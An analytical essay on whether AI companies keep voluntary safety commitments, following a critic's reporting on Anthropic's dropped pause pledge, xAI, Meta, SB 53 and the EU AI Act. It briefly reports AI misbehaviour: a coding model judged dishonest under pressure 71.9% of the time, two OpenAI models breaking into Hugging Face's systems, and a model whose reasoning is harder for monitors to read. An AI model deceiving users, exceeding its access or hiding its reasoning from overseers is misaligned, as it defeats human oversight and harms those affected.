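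Fortune reported that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team less computing power than it had promised. Lovely relayed this allegation but has not established it independently, and it is hard to check because outsiders cannot see how a company divides its computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, the same month its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". If Fortune was right, this is a clearer broken promise than any change to the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI had named a specific share and no later policy released the company from providing it.

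### Anthropic's pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its RSP with a comprehensive rewrite that dropped a pledge from 2023. Anthropic had committed to pause the development of more powerful models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with the safeguards that its own levels required. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it called this commitment perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy and said it was adopting the RSP unilaterally.

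As Landymore reported in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models. He saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cited an anti-regulatory political climate.

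Landymore noted that, on the same day, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic an ultimatum to loosen its restrictions on military use. But that dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the pledge to pause had no obvious bearing on either.

Kaplan's denial is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic had once advertised the pledge, but the company had already weakened it. In 2023 Anthropic had allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state on course to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened this exception in a footnote. Anthropic could now consider lowering its safeguards if any competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic lowered them, it would also acknowledge the overall risk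 and press the US government to regulate. Its changelog describes the most notable changes in that version but omits the wider exception. The exception was arguably more important than the change Lovely wrote about in May 2025, but his article did not mention it.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also rewrote the policy because the old version gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause.

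Events earlier that month suggest the problem was real. Under the old policy, once a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a detailed case that it had controlled the risk of models pursuing their own goals. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it removed the threshold and the duty to make the case, leaving a higher threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress.

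This was the third time in a year that Anthropic had relaxed a requirement when a model was close to triggering it. The first two were the ASL-4 tests and the insider rules. The timing does not prove bad faith, since a company may discover that a rule is unworkable only when it has to apply it, but it does mean that outsiders should give less weight to Anthropic's promises about future models than to the safeguards it already has in place.

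Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections and committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally. It also set nonbinding public safety goals. It had planned to require stronger security against theft by states of itself, but made this a recommendation for the whole industry instead. It dropped the ASL-4 standards, which Williams and Freund say it had never clearly defined. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow.

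Anthropic flagged this change prominently and explained it at length, which met Lovely's demand for openness, but the change plainly reneged on the original pledge. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's promise at Seoul to hold back models whose risks it could not control. In April 2026 the company clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, but it did not promise to do so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, still separates industry-wide recommendations from the company's own plans. Lovely is not known to have commented on the removal of the pledge.

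### Revisions at Meta, xAI and Google

Revisions can also make a policy stricter. Meta (2025) originally reserved its highest risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that could lead to catastrophe. Few models would qualify if a rival's product could enable the same attack. In the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta instead considers whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario. Meta also adds loss of control over AI to the covered risks and promises a detailed safety report with each frontier release.

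However, Meta loosened its language about stopping development. It originally wrote in the introduction that if it could not reduce a critical risk, it would "stop development and implement the measures" in an accompanying table. It now writes there only that it will implement the measures. Elsewhere it says it would develop or deploy a dangerous model "when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated", which implies a halt until then, but less directly.

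Google and OpenAI have also updated their frameworks, but Lovely is not known to have written about these later revisions or those at Meta and xAI.

xAI took about six months to replace a draft framework that it had planned to update within three. In the final version, published in August 2025, it left out the draft's test thresholds and set new ones. One allowed it to release a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. About a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1 and reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that the result raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant, but its framework contained no such exception. If xAI had raised the threshold first, it could have released the same model without breaking its policy.

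## Lovely's case that voluntary commitments will not hold

xAI both set its own limit on dishonesty and excused a model that exceeded it. Lovely's case against self-regulation starts from arrangements like this, in which the company that makes a promise also decides whether it has kept it. He has made the case in interviews, newsletter posts and his book, and it comes down to four claims:

- companies judge their own compliance
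- a company that breaks a promise loses some reputation and little else
- competition makes promises more expensive to keep as models become more capable
- companies lobby against laws that would turn their promises into duties

Lovely's case depends heavily on his claim about competition, because without that pressure companies might keep their promises even if nobody could punish them. He was already making this claim in early 2024, when he argued in *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism* that developers would become harder to rein in as their systems grew more valuable. He wrote that people who think they could simply unplug a dangerous AI might find it easier to unplug the New York Stock Exchange.

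The claim about reputation is nearly right, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text contains a penalty. But American consumer law forbids companies from deceiving their customers. A regulator could in principle apply it to a false safety promise, though it is hard to prove that a company has broken a vague promise.

### Lobbying and SB 1047

The claim about lobbying rests largely on SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Much of this resembled what the companies promised at Seoul that May. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting that it singled out models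 by size and cost, regardless of how they were used.

In his coverage of the bill for The Nation, Lovely argued that AI executives who had called for regulation turned against it once a legislature tried to enact it. OpenAI is the clearest example. It opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, saying such rules should come from the federal government. Meta also objected. Google and Anthropic asked for substantial changes, which does not amount to opposing any law, and Anthropic later concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

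Elon Musk supported SB 1047, although it would have covered xAI. Jacobin repeats Lovely's observation that Musk sided on the bill with a large trade union against the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen. Lovely's claim therefore holds for some companies but not for the whole industry.

In September 2026 Lovely wrote again about the companies' political influence, in a post on Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the fund's backers. OpenAI says it is not responsible for the fund, but Lovely wrote in his headline that only OpenAI's employees seem to believe that.

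### How companies score on the White House commitments

Lovely writes about cases in which something appears to have gone wrong, so his articles cannot show how often companies keep their word. In October 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues reported a broader test in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria, each taken word for word from the official text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it had met the criterion. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and criterion. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

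The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. All 16 companies had reported on what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every risk the text lists.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of them scored zero and the average was about 17%. The body of the paper also gives the average as 22.9%, but that is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds. They did best on labelling AI-generated images and sound, with 92%, partly because the eight companies that make no such models got full marks.

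Wang and colleagues also found evidence that companies judge themselves generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share safety information with governments and other companies, but it counted material it had published openly. Salesforce took credit for paying outsiders who find security flaws, without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems. The researchers gave neither company the point.

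However, a zero may mean that a company did the work but published no evidence. Apart from pledging to publish safety reports, the companies never promised to document their compliance publicly, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. A point doesn't prove good conduct either. Meta got one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

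The scores also cannot show whether signing changed the companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, and the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. They scored only each company's flagship model, so a dispute like the one over GPT-4.1 would not have affected the results.

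### The AI Safety Index

Most of the disputes about missing reports and rewritten policies came after the study's cut-off date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers that later period. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The two assessments measure different things, so the table does not show whether a company improved or declined.

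| Company | White House commitments, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Overall safety grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C |
| Google | 77% | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ |
| xAI | Did not sign | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. They called this "moving the goalposts". This finding is the best independent support for Lovely's claim about competition, because four rivals loosened the same kind of promise. It doesn't prove that competition was the cause, but Anthropic cited its rivals' progress as a reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

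The institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. They relied mostly on public documents, plus a survey that four of the nine companies, including xAI and Mistral, did not answer. A company that discloses little may therefore get a worse grade than its precautions deserve. Mistral, which also got an F, told Axios that the index penalises developers who release their model weights and let customers build their own safety controls.

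The index also provides some evidence that reputation matters to companies. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of them now took part, after almost no interest at first. He has an obvious stake in the survey's success, but the participation figure is a fact. Lovely is not known to have written about either assessment.

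### A norm that had mostly held

In a September 2026 post on Obsolete, Lovely conceded that self-regulation had "largely worked" in keeping companies away from dangerous but tempting training techniques. He then accused OpenAI of breaking that norm with its new model, Astra, by making models more capable but harder to understand.

The accusation concerns a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself while working through a hard problem. Developers read these notes to catch a model that is cheating or deceiving them. Lovely relied on The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns*, which reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source had told The Information that Astra could do more of its reasoning internally before writing anything down.

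OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on social media that "we care deeply" about monitoring chains of thought. Hashim (2026) reported in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Pachocki did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. Pachocki argued that its use was limited, since the computation Astra can do in a single step is within a factor of two of GPT-4, a 2023 model. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to this technique, and promised more details later.

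*Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several critics feared other companies would copy the technique used in Astra and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had criticised its Preparedness Framework, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry.

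Lovely compared the technique to cloning humans, which is too strong for what Hashim described as a very small but potentially significant step. OpenAI also did not break a voluntary commitment, because neither the White House nor the Seoul text mentions chains of thought. The closest thing to a written rule is a recommendation in a 2025 paper that developers evaluate and report how well people can monitor their models' reasoning. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote that paper.

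Still, the episode counts against the view that companies will restrain themselves when the danger is clear enough. Researchers at rival companies had agreed on the value of readable reasoning, and at least one company apparently gave up some of it for better performance. Lovely thought it "probably not an accident" that this happened after OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic. The timing fits his argument, but it is the only evidence he offered.

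### Objections

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that nobody knows enough yet to write good permanent rules. Wang and colleagues partly agree, saying that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches and can apply across countries with very different legal systems. Lovely also agrees that safety policies have to change. But new knowledge should sometimes make a policy stricter, as it did in parts of Meta's framework. New knowledge also does not readily explain why four companies all weakened their commitments to pause.

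Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals is harder to answer. It is consistent with Lovely's claim that competition makes promises hard to keep, but it is also a reason not to ask any one company to keep them regardless of the consequences. A law that binds every company in a country would remove the problem there, but it would not bind developers elsewhere, and the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's index all scored D- or F.

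Lovely's own work may also encourage companies to make vaguer promises. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 was unusually specific, so he could catch the company dropping it. A rival that had promised only to "manage risks responsibly" would have given him nothing to check. If precise promises mostly bring companies bad press, they will learn to make vague ones. No study has shown that this is happening, and the index creates the opposite incentive, since it ranked Anthropic first and gave its safety framework a B-. But companies still have an incentive to be vague, and they can't be expected to resist it for long.

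Wang and colleagues suggest that governments write precise commitments themselves and require companies to report on them regularly. They also want commitments to suit each company's business, because some signatories promised to guard model weights even though they developed few or no models.

### What SB 53 and the EU AI Act now require

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and its main requirements are for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. The report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside testers.

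Those rules would have settled several of the earlier disputes. If Grok 4 was large enough to be covered, xAI could not lawfully have waited six weeks to publish its report. Google would have had a slightly better defense over Gemini 2.5 Pro, because SB 53 does not count a release whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. But Google would have had difficulty describing a release to hundreds of millions of users that way.

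SB 53 also requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The company may still weaken the framework, as long as it does so openly. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not forbid releasing an unreasonably dangerous model. It makes companies keep promises they write themselves, which gives them another reason to write vague ones. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for companies of this size.

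The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

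A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to give the AI Office a framework and a report on each model, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they set in advance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, although the Act still binds Meta.

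Constantin noted that under the code, companies send the AI Office the kind of reports Pachocki and his co-authors had asked for. This gives a regulator information that OpenAI might not otherwise have disclosed. It helps journalists less, because companies do not have to publish the reports in full. Lovely usually compares public documents, which would not reveal whether a company had told the AI Office the truth.

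### From enforceable rules to stopping the race

In 2024 Lovely defended SB 1047 and told Current Affairs why companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. By the summer of 2026 he wanted much more than regulation. In a 28 July post, "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence", he welcomed a letter from the AI industry but thought it did not go far enough.

A week later, Lovely wrote an essay for TIME, *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure that two of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He thinks the companies are trying to build a "universal labor-replacing machine". He called this dangerous and undemocratic, because the effects would be irreversible and would reach people who had no say. He argued that companies should not pursue such machines without strong public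 support and a scientific consensus on safety. A 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute had set nearly the same conditions for lifting a proposed ban on superintelligence.

Lovely acknowledged that much about the break-in was still unknown, including what instructions the models had received, but wrote that the details would not change his conclusion. Those details matter a good deal to anyone deciding which safety rules would have prevented the incident, though they may not affect his argument about democracy.

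Lovely was blunter in a September post on OpenAI in his newsletter, Obsolete. He wrote that no one can be trusted to build AI designed to replace people, and that companies "shouldn't even be allowed to try". He also complained that OpenAI had kept outside investigators away from a related incident on its servers. On 10 September The Guardian published his article "We have started losing control of AI. It's time to shut it down". Editors often write headlines, but the demand is close to what he had already written in Obsolete.

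This changes how he judges companies. A company could publish every safety report on time, never weaken its framework, and still be doing something Lovely wants to stop. Readers can accept his findings about broken promises without accepting that conclusion. He is giving his share of the book's royalties to Irreplaceable, a group organising a movement to stop the race.

The book connects the two positions. According to Jacobin, it divides the AI debate into worriers who fear catastrophe, accelerationists who want to build faster, and critics who think the industry is selling hype. Lovely calls himself a "reformer" and argues that present harms and possible catastrophes both come from "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". He wants to stop the industry's central project. As evidence of that project, he points to OpenAI's charter, which defines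 artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work".

Jacobin's reviewer, Christopher Webb, admitted that it might sound tendentious or even paranoid to say a tiny group is trying to make everyone obsolete, but found that the companies had been candid about their aims. He thought Lovely dealt successfully with most of the rival camps' arguments. The book's website, which selects for praise, also quotes Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Greg Conti, an editor at the magazine Compact.

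A short, less friendly comment from the Hoover Institution, written before the book came out, cast Lovely as one of the "prophets" in a misleading contest between machines and humans. It argued that people will determine what AI becomes through the uses they design for it. The criticism applies more to the book's title than to its argument. Lovely also believes people can choose what happens, but he thinks a few companies are currently making the choice for them.
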